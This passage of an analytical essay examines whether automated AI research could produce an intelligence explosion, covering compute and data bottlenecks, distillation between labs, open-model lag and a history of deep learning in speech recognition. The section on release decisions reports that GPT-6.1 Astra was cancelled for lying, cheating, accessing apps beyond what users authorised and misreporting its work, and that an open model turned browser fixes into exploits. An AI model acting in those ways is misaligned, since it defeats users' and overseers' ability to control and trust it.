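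Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the best models, not just FLOP. Models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as people do when they can't replace something that has become more expensive. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values aren't possible in Whitfill and Wu's model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour can't replace frontier-size experiments at all.

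The same spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need compute for. The data are also too poor to decide between them, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch estimates that experiments use nine times as much compute as final runs, though the two figures probably define training differently. Because the method relies on changes over time, a wrong but constant ratio would do little harm, but one that shifted over the decade could invalidate the results, especially the one for frontier-size experiments. Even the finding of strong substitution is fragile, since another way of calculating compute prices lowered the elasticity to 0.89.

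A company could learn more by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing their progress. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill propose such experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### When progress would accelerate itself

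When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then look for the next improvement. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. If A is algorithmic efficiency, a simple model is

growth rate of A = c × Y^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant and Y is research effort. λ is at most 1, and it is lower if additional researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder improvements become to find after researchers have found the easy ones.

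Suppose AI systems do all the research and compute for experiments isn't a limit, so that research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time only if λ/β, called the return to research effort, is above 1. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, for example, the return is 1.5, and the growth rate doubles each time A rises eightfold. With λ = 1 and β = 2, the return is 0.5, and the growth rate halves each time A doubles.

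When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from history. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that at these values progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared.

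Compute could be such a bottleneck. If compute and labour are complements, research effort reaches a ceiling while discoveries keep getting harder, so progress eventually slows. In the intermediate case, where r approaches 0, adding AI labour keeps raising research effort without limit, but the gain is scaled by labour's share. Ho and Whitfill considered a compute share of two thirds, which leaves labour with one third and cuts the effective return to a third of its former value. The range would fall from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

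Time is another limit. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI progress can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. Large training runs can now take three months or more. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training, which takes less time, but nobody knows how much improvement that can bring. Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity in a finite time.

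### Davidson's case against a compute limit

Tom Davidson, who updated Cotra's forecasting model, thinks compute probably wouldn't stop such a loop in its early stages. He argued this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He was answering critics at Epoch AI, who had borrowed an elasticity of about 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing. At that elasticity (r = −0.4), even unlimited AI labour would make progress less than six times faster.

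Davidson doubts that studies of factories are a good guide to AI research. They usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automating research could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Studies over longer periods also tend to find that labour and capital can replace each other more easily, perhaps because firms have time to reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks.

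Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power that research experiments need. If efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. A critic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over ten years, as the largest training runs have grown faster than the global supply of compute.

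This history is good evidence that researchers don't need a fixed number of frontier-size experiments. It is much weaker evidence that they could do without growth in compute, because their smaller experiments also used more compute every year. The number of researchers was growing rapidly too, but it has never done so while compute stayed constant, so everyone in this debate has to extrapolate.

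Davidson's best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0. He says the difference between those values hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but in his own formula it matters sooner. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The companies employ thousands, so labour would rise about a thousandfold. With a = 0.5, that makes progress about 32 times faster as r approaches 0, but only 10 times faster at r = −0.2. Even a tenfold speedup would be dramatic, but Davidson gave only a 10 to 40 percent chance that algorithms alone would raise effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold within a year.

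### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Davidson's essay mostly concerns the compute needed to find better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that companies may also need more training compute to benefit from them, as in its min(A, T) × T example. Automated researchers might design an excellent algorithm for training runs a thousand times larger than their company could afford, and the company couldn't use it or check that it worked. James Tillman and Davidson discuss the related problem of AI researchers with small experiment budgets in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

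The paper also offers a reason for doubt, since researchers may have found so many algorithms that do best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. An algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, which would need only about ten H100s, would avoid the problem altogether. But nobody has shown how much progress small runs can produce.

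Davidson now takes this limit seriously. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he considers that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve the return to research effort, and he writes that it "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, which is entirely below the threshold. This is a more serious problem for his view than the comparison with manufacturing, because it applies even if AI researchers need very few experiments.

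### Data as a third limit

Models also need data to learn from, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers partly avoid this limit by using reinforcement learning. The same method suits some AI research, because a computer can measure whether a change reduces the computing power needed for training.

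Davidson expects a lack of data to slow an automated research loop but not to stop it. Better algorithms get the same ability from less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. He expects trouble when AI systems surpass the best human experts. Developers can now improve their data by filtering out bad examples or paying specialists for good ones, but no human can demonstrate superhuman work. AI systems would also invent techniques that no textbook or public code explains, and might at first understand them less well than the old ones. Davidson thinks these problems might lengthen each step by, say, 50 percent without preventing it from being faster than the last.

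In the simple model, a constant handicap like this lowers c and leaves the return to research effort unchanged, so his conclusion follows. But if useful data gets steadily harder to make as AI systems move further beyond human ability, the handicap grows, β rises, and the return could fall below 1. The historical estimates may also be too optimistic. Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than better recipes in small models, and some of the gains from data, such as those from removing junk from web pages, are hard to repeat.

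Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more pessimistic than Davidson. He told Transformer (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*) that AI research includes many skills that people learn only through experience, such as choosing promising projects and running very large computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Companies could record experts at work, but Reed expects the first attempts to fail and thinks such delays could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, says the company is already short of experts to design them.

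*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* extends this argument to work outside AI research. Most skills take practice, and for many jobs the records a model would practise on don't exist. Davidson replies that automated researchers could discover a learning algorithm that needs only as much experience as a person does. He points out that AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go. But it had a perfect simulation of each game, and no such simulation exists for running a company.

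AI systems could become extremely good at making training cheaper, which is easy to measure, while improving more slowly at work that is hard to check. Rapid progress in AI research therefore might not bring rapid progress in everything else, which matters for the date of human-level AI. But these systems might also use their skill to find a learning algorithm that lets them catch up on the work that is hard to check.

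### How much AI research AI systems do now

Anthropic has published a measure of how much of its research is done by its Claude models. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

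Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI work carries risks. The rise is too large to dismiss as measurement error, but a share of the work doesn't measure speed. If the 26 percent represented working time and Claude did that part instantly, the remaining 74 percent would limit the overall speedup to a factor of 1.35. Claude's help with the rest could raise this, while a shortage of compute for experiments could lower it.

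*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares present gains with those needed for progress to accelerate itself. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, raises the score by about 6.5 points, and the paper assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. It also assumes a return to research effort of 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

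To estimate the actual effect, the paper compares two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

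Even 9 percent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. The threshold is just as uncertain, and would be 8 percent with a return of 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. Averaging over 16 points also obscures any recent increase, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

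In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Naam (2026) concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration in the measurements so far. He argues that even the present pace takes exponentially growing resources, so AI systems may have to contribute more and more just to prevent a slowdown. Naam still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, and warns that forecasters have often underestimated it. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains haven't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

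How close depends partly on whether AI systems can help with all of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an example in which the cost of training is the sum of two parts and AI can improve only one of them. If the parts start out equal, reducing one almost to zero only doubles overall efficiency, so progress would speed up for a while and then stall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes running more AI researchers on the same chips from reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. Its model explicitly leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so it can't settle whether those limits would stop the loop.

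METR tested how far AI agents get when they have more money to spend. It asked them to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. From interviews with human contributors, METR estimated that their labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of additional speed. Returns diminished much more slowly for spending on human labour than for spending on agents.

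## From a laboratory result to a service others can use

A developer that has a better algorithm working in the laboratory needs enough chips to run copies for customers before it can sell the result as a service. It also has to decide that letting customers use it is safe and worthwhile. Other developers can offer something similar only once they have worked out how to make it.

### How developers copy one another

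Reasoning models spread quickly from one company to the next. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI kept the training recipe secret and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. DeepSeek published a paper on the training and released the model's weights (the values of its parameters), so anyone with enough hardware could run or modify it. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that several other developers also followed o1 within months. DeepSeek may have used much less compute than OpenAI, since Epoch estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as high.

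The four months start at OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI must have had the method working for some time before that, so the copy came more than four months after the first working version.

Researchers spread this kind of knowledge when they gossip, change employers, or reconstruct a method from what its inventors have made public. News of a success alone also helps it spread, because a company will commit people and chips to an approach once a rival has shown that it works. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public.

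Ho doubts that any of this helps developers with little compute very much. Researchers move in both directions, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career staff about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Large companies also read the papers that small ones publish. A developer that learned a rival's whole recipe today would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. If progress came in the abrupt local jump that Byrnes expects, a three-month delay could leave everyone else far behind.

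Secrecy slows copying. In the mathematical model behind *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), anyone who can see the best existing solution can make small improvements to it. If its owner hides it, only the owner can refine it, and everyone else has to beat it without seeing it. AI companies can't hide their work completely, though, because customers have to be able to use the finished model.

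Rivals can also send a company's model a large number of questions and train their own models on the replies, which is a form of distillation. In an experiment for *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-3B, this way. Its score on school arithmetic problems rose from 0.76 percent to 3.43 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and to between 52 and 55 percent when the training data also included written reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. The reasoning helped much less on harder competition problems, where answers alone raised the score from 1 to 11 percent and adding the reasoning raised it to between 12 and 16 percent. Summaries of the reasoning generally helped less than the full text, which gives companies a motive for hiding the full text.

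The arithmetic result is less dramatic than it looks, because Meta's fine-tuned version of the same small model scores almost 78 percent on those problems. Much of the gain probably came from teaching the model to use abilities it already had.

Small models also can't learn everything a larger model can do. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent. Of the smaller models trained on its outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not enough to make up for the roughly tenfold compute disadvantage that many Chinese and open-model companies face. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings must still do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

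About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training on Claude's replies. Google has complained too, and Fast Company Middle East reports that somebody allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn why it works so well. Even at 10,000 tokens a reply, 100,000 prompts would yield only 1 billion tokens, a quarter of the amount needed to distil R1.

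### How far open models lag

The release of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is the best-measured form of copying. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models on its capabilities index by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It put the average at four months, or 8 points, for January to May 2026.

For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. A statistical near-tie therefore counts as catching up. If the open model has to score higher, the lag in 2026 is six months.

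The real lag is probably longer still, because developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests, and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests, and the results suggest that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the people who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

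The average also covers very different cases. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, whereas R1 arrived four months after the preview of o1. A model may also score well long before anyone relies on it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that two open models of summer 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the programming that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the claim suggests that open models became useful about a year and a half after R1's famous test results. Meanwhile, as Interconnects points out, the best closed models keep taking on more valuable tasks, so open models never finish catching up.

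Epoch's figure also measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open one. A forecaster would rather know how long open developers will take to match today's best closed model. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, treats that time as separate and less certain, since it depends on both sides' future compute and talent. That time could be much longer than four months if the leaders had a method that their rivals couldn't work out.

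### Advances that stay inside one company

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for such methods in the results of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release date and developer, and treated the variation these didn't explain as specific to that model. Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold. Some developers' advantages were larger. Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers, but DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied within a company, by a factor of 41 between its better and worse models.

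Company methods mattered much less for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of the best model's performance in their first period, and 88 percent in their last, to training compute. If they are right, a competitor with enough chips could stay near the frontier without knowing the leader's secrets. Those secrets would be more useful to a competitor with few chips, but mainly for making small models that match what large ones could already do.

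The 88 percent figure is open to doubt for several reasons. It depends on an outside guess that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train, which is eight times Epoch's estimate for the later Grok 4. If the guess is too high, the figure overstates compute's role, although Mertens and colleagues found the same general pattern without the guessed figures. Their central estimate gives OpenAI roughly a tenfold efficiency advantage over small developers, but the uncertainty is so large that OpenAI may have no advantage. A company's advantage also need not come from secrets, since it includes good engineering, good data and access to another model's outputs. Microsoft, which was practically tied with Nvidia as the most efficient company in the study, trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models.

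The study also leaves out reasoning models, because the data don't show how much compute they use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. Reasoning was the most important algorithmic advance of those years, so the study is a weak guide to how long a company could keep a comparable discovery to itself.

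### How many workers one data center could run

Suppose a company has a human-level system and wants to sell its labour. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If cooling adds about a tenth, the total is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A one-gigawatt data center could therefore run about 700,000 H100s.

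If each chip runs one system at human speed, the company has the equivalent of 700,000 workers. The systems can run all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job, so they do the work of about 2.9 million full-time employees. The United States has about 160 million workers, so this would add about 2 percent to its labour supply.

| Workers per chip | Workers running at once | Full-time equivalents | Share of US employment |
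|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,000 | 29,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 700,000 | 2.9 million | 2% |
| 10 | 7 million | 29 million | 18% |
| 100 | 70 million | 290 million | 180% |

The result depends far more on the number of workers per chip than on anything else, because that number varies 10,000-fold in the table, while the power per chip is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three. The top row is for a mind that needs 10^17 FLOP per second, the upper end of Carlsmith's main range, and the second row uses his central figure. The bottom row is for a language model with 100 billion parameters, working at human reading speed on a chip that reaches a tenth of its rated speed. Nobody knows whether a model of that size could do a whole job, or how many tokens of reasoning it would need for each sentence of useful work.

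Memory limits could sharply lower the number of workers that existing chips support. A language model stores some intermediate results for every token in its context. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B needs about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a worker with a million tokens of company history in its context would need 330 gigabytes, more than four H100s can hold. DeepSeek's V3 compresses these results to about 0.07 megabytes per token. The same million tokens would then fit in one chip's memory, with the model's parameters stored elsewhere and shared among many workers. Better algorithms can therefore raise the number of workers without adding chips.

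In the second row of the table, even ten such data centers would supply less than a fifth as much labour as Americans do now. The company would probably sell this labour to the highest bidders or keep it for its own research, and ordinary customers would have to wait for more chips. So even if only a missing algorithm had delayed the invention of human-level AI, a shortage of hardware could still delay its spread.

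### Falling prices for the same ability

This shortage should ease as each task comes to need less computing. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the price per token for models that reached a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across several tests and scores, with a median of 50-fold. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year.

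The cost of a finished task falls more slowly, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) accounts for this by measuring the price of running a whole test, which fell 5- to 10-fold a year for a given level of performance. Part of that decline came from competition and cheaper hardware, and the paper attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms.

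The slowest of these figures is the safest guide to capacity, because a company can lower its prices by halving its profit margin without being able to serve more users. An algorithm that needs a third of the computation lets the same chips do three times the work. If efficiency tripled every year, a chip that could do the work of one person would do the work of 27 after three years, and the data center in the example would go from the equivalent of 2 percent of American employment to about 50 percent with no new chips. However, these rates come from tests that models could already pass, and efficiency might improve more slowly for work as varied as a whole job.

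Cheap models may never catch up with expensive ones in every respect. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether they catch up depends on what the user values. It assumes a scaling law in which error is proportional to C^(−0.154), where C is compute, so halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. Suppose two developers start with an error rate of 20 percent. One has a growing budget and increases its effective compute tenfold a year, while the other has a fixed budget and increases its effective compute threefold a year through better chips and algorithms.

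After five years their error rates are 3.4 and 8.6 percent, and after ten years 0.6 and 3.7 percent. The difference in accuracy has shrunk from 5.2 to 3.1 percentage points and will eventually disappear. But if these are the error rates for each step of a long task, the length of task a model can finish reliably is roughly proportional to one divided by its error rate. On that measure the leader's advantage has grown from 2.5 times to 6.4 times, and it keeps growing.

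In chess, the cheap version is good enough. Any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a stronger program. But a company that wants an AI system to run a year-long project alone might always find a stronger system worth paying for. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that both developers benefit from the same algorithmic progress. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, the cheaper models would take longer to catch up, even on tasks with a natural limit.

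### The decision to release

A developer with both the model and the chips may still refuse to sell access. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, so programmers and researchers could use the model, but most security workers could not use its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it planned to widen access to these features through a special programme.

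OpenAI went further with the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its planned October release. It confirmed the decision on 28 September and gave no new date (Mediafax, *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*). People had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), but it failed to meet safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as shirking tasks less often. But it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised or tell them accurately what it had done.

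Both faults matter more the longer a system works without supervision, and working unsupervised for long periods was meant to be the model's main advantage. Human-level AI would work alone for even longer, so a developer could have a system able to do most jobs and then spend months or years making it reliable enough to sell.

Developers may also hold a model back for profit. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. A company could use such a model to speed up its own work and sell a weaker version. Some participants mentioned the pressure to earn money, leaks by insiders and a habit of boasting about new abilities as reasons this might not happen.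 The sample is small, and the answers are predictions about a situation that hasn't yet arisen.

Withholding a model also makes it harder to copy, because rivals can't train on its replies. But they can still develop the same abilities themselves. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. If that lag held for Astra's restricted features, open models would match them around March or April 2027. They might take longer, since the companies now have a stronger reason to hide their best work.

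Epoch also tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks that needed a single click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. OpenAI can change who has access to Astra's cyber features at any time, but Z.ai can't recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

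## How deep learning for speech recognition reached smartphones

Researchers and companies published error rates at almost every step as deep learning moved into speech recognition between 2009 and 2019, so the time from laboratory to product is fairly easy to measure. People had already tried neural networks for speech around 1990 and mostly given up. The reasons they worked twenty years later bear on whether the bottleneck was hardware or algorithms.

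### The older method

A speech recognizer has to find the sequence of words W that best explains a recorded sound O. It does this by choosing the W that maximises

p(O|W) × p(W)

The first factor comes from an acoustic model and is the probability that those words would produce that sound. The second comes from a language model and is the probability that anyone would say those words, which is higher for "call mom" than for "call mob".

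For decades most acoustic models combined two statistical tools. A hidden Markov model handles timing by treating each speech sound as a short chain of states, such as a beginning, middle and end, each of which can last for a shorter or longer time. People pronounce a sound differently depending on the sounds around it, so a large system has separate states for different contexts, often thousands in all. A Gaussian mixture model scores how well each slice of audio fits each state. The computer summarises the sound every 10 milliseconds in a few dozen numbers, and the mixture describes the typical values of those numbers as a weighted sum of bell curves.

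Mixtures of bell curves are easy to train, but they can need a great many parameters. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) compare the problem to describing points near the surface of a sphere. The right kind of model needs only a few parameters, but a mixture needs a very large number of bell curves to cover the surface. They expect speech to be similar, because a few moving parts in the mouth and throat produce it.

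A deep neural network, which has several layers between its input and output, replaced only the mixtures. It typically takes in about 11 neighbouring slices of audio and gives the probability that the speaker is in each state. The hidden Markov model uses the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, so engineers divide the network's output by how common the state is. If the network gives a probability of 2 percent to a state that makes up 0.1 percent of the training audio, the score is 20. The pronunciation dictionary, language model and search through possible sentences can stay the same.

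### From Toronto to Android

In 2009 Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton at the University of Toronto tested a deep network on TIMIT, a small standard collection of recorded sentences (*Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*). It got 23.0 percent of the individual speech sounds wrong, compared with 24.4 percent for the best earlier method. This was a modest gain on an easy test, and improvements on TIMIT often fail to carry over to larger vocabularies. According to Vanhoucke's 2013 slides, *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning*, Li Deng of Microsoft reviewed the work, didn't believe any of it, and asked for tables of the network's mistakes as proof.

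In the summer of 2010 Deng, his colleague Dong Yu and George Dahl, a visiting student from Toronto, applied the method to recordings from Bing's mobile voice search. The share of sentences with at least one error fell from 36.2 to 30.4 percent. Yu told Knies, in *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search*, that he didn't sleep the night they got this result. He had made it possible by having the network predict 761 context-dependent states, the kind large recognizers already used, instead of the simpler states in the TIMIT experiments.

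The result that convinced many others came a year later. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, used Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations, and reduced the proportion of wrong words from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. Other Toronto students had meanwhile taken the method to IBM and Google. In 2012 the Toronto group and the three companies published their results together in the paper by Hinton and colleagues:

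| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with mixtures | Error with a deep network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

Navdeep Jaitly, the student who went to Google, arrived in the summer of 2011, and within three months deep learning had cut errors by about 10 percent. A year after he arrived, in July 2012, Google released it in Android Jelly Bean, a version of its phone software. Vanhoucke announced the change that August in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (2012), reporting that it had cut errors by more than 20 percent. Users had the new recognizer before the researchers presented their paper on it, *Application of Pretrained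 Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012), at a conference in September.

Microsoft had the first result on a large vocabulary, but its new Bing voice search for Windows Phone did not come out until 2013. Knies reports that it made 15 percent fewer word errors and was twice as fast. By 2014, nearly all the best recognizers used deep networks, according to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Maas, Qi and colleagues, 2014).

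Google then switched to recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs, whose memory lets them use the order of sounds over a longer stretch of speech. A Toronto team had published good results with them on TIMIT in May 2013, and *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* later described ways to make them faster and more accurate on large vocabularies. Google put recurrent networks into its Android and iPhone apps in September 2015, according to *Google improves voice search (again) for its mobile apps* (Harris, 2015). Google had also added background noise and echoes to the training recordings.

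The second change moved recognition from Google's servers to the phone. The server system's dictionary, language model and acoustic model combined into a search graph of almost 2 gigabytes, too large for a phone to hold easily. *An All-Neural On-Device Speech Recognizer* (Schalkwyk, 2019) describes a single network that turned sound directly into letters and was as accurate as the server system. Google compressed it from 450 megabytes to 80 and released it in March 2019, at first only on its own Pixel phones and only in American English.

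| Change | Research result | Product | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network at Microsoft | Summer 2010 | Bing voice search, 2013 | About 3 years |
| Deep network at Google | Summer 2011 | Android Jelly Bean, July 2012 | About 1 year |
| Recurrent network | May 2013 | Google's mobile apps, September 2015 | 2 years 4 months |
| Single network on the phone | About 2014 | Pixel phones, March 2019 | About 5 years |

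Some of these starting points are less certain than others. The last is Schalkwyk's rough date for when researchers began to concentrate on single networks, years before they had one that was both accurate and small. Google also had a 40-megabyte dictation system running on a 2011 phone by June 2013, though it was presumably less accurate than the one on its servers. If we count from the Toronto experiment instead of Google's own, the deep network took about two and a half years to reach Android.

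### What had been missing

Around 1990, researchers were already combining neural networks with hidden Markov models in much the same way as in 2012. Their networks usually had a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Jaitly and colleagues explain that Gaussian mixture models overtook neural networks because engineers could train the mixtures with less computation, divide the training among many machines and adapt the models to each speaker.

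Seide and colleagues' experiments come close to repeating that contest with modern data. On Switchboard, the mixtures got 27.4 percent of words wrong. A network with one very wide hidden layer that saw a single slice of audio at a time did worse, at 29.4 percent. Showing the network five more slices on each side reduced its errors to 25.7 percent. Arranging the same number of parameters in seven layers reduced them to 19.6 percent, and two refinements reduced them further to 18.5 percent.

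The largest gain therefore came from depth, an algorithmic change that added no parameters and hardly any computation. But researchers in 1990 could not have found out that the deep network was better on this task, because their computers were too slow to train either network. Each had about 45 million parameters, so by the rule of six operations per parameter (here for each slice of audio), one pass through the 309 hours takes about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of 1990, would have needed more than four months for each pass, even at its peak speed.

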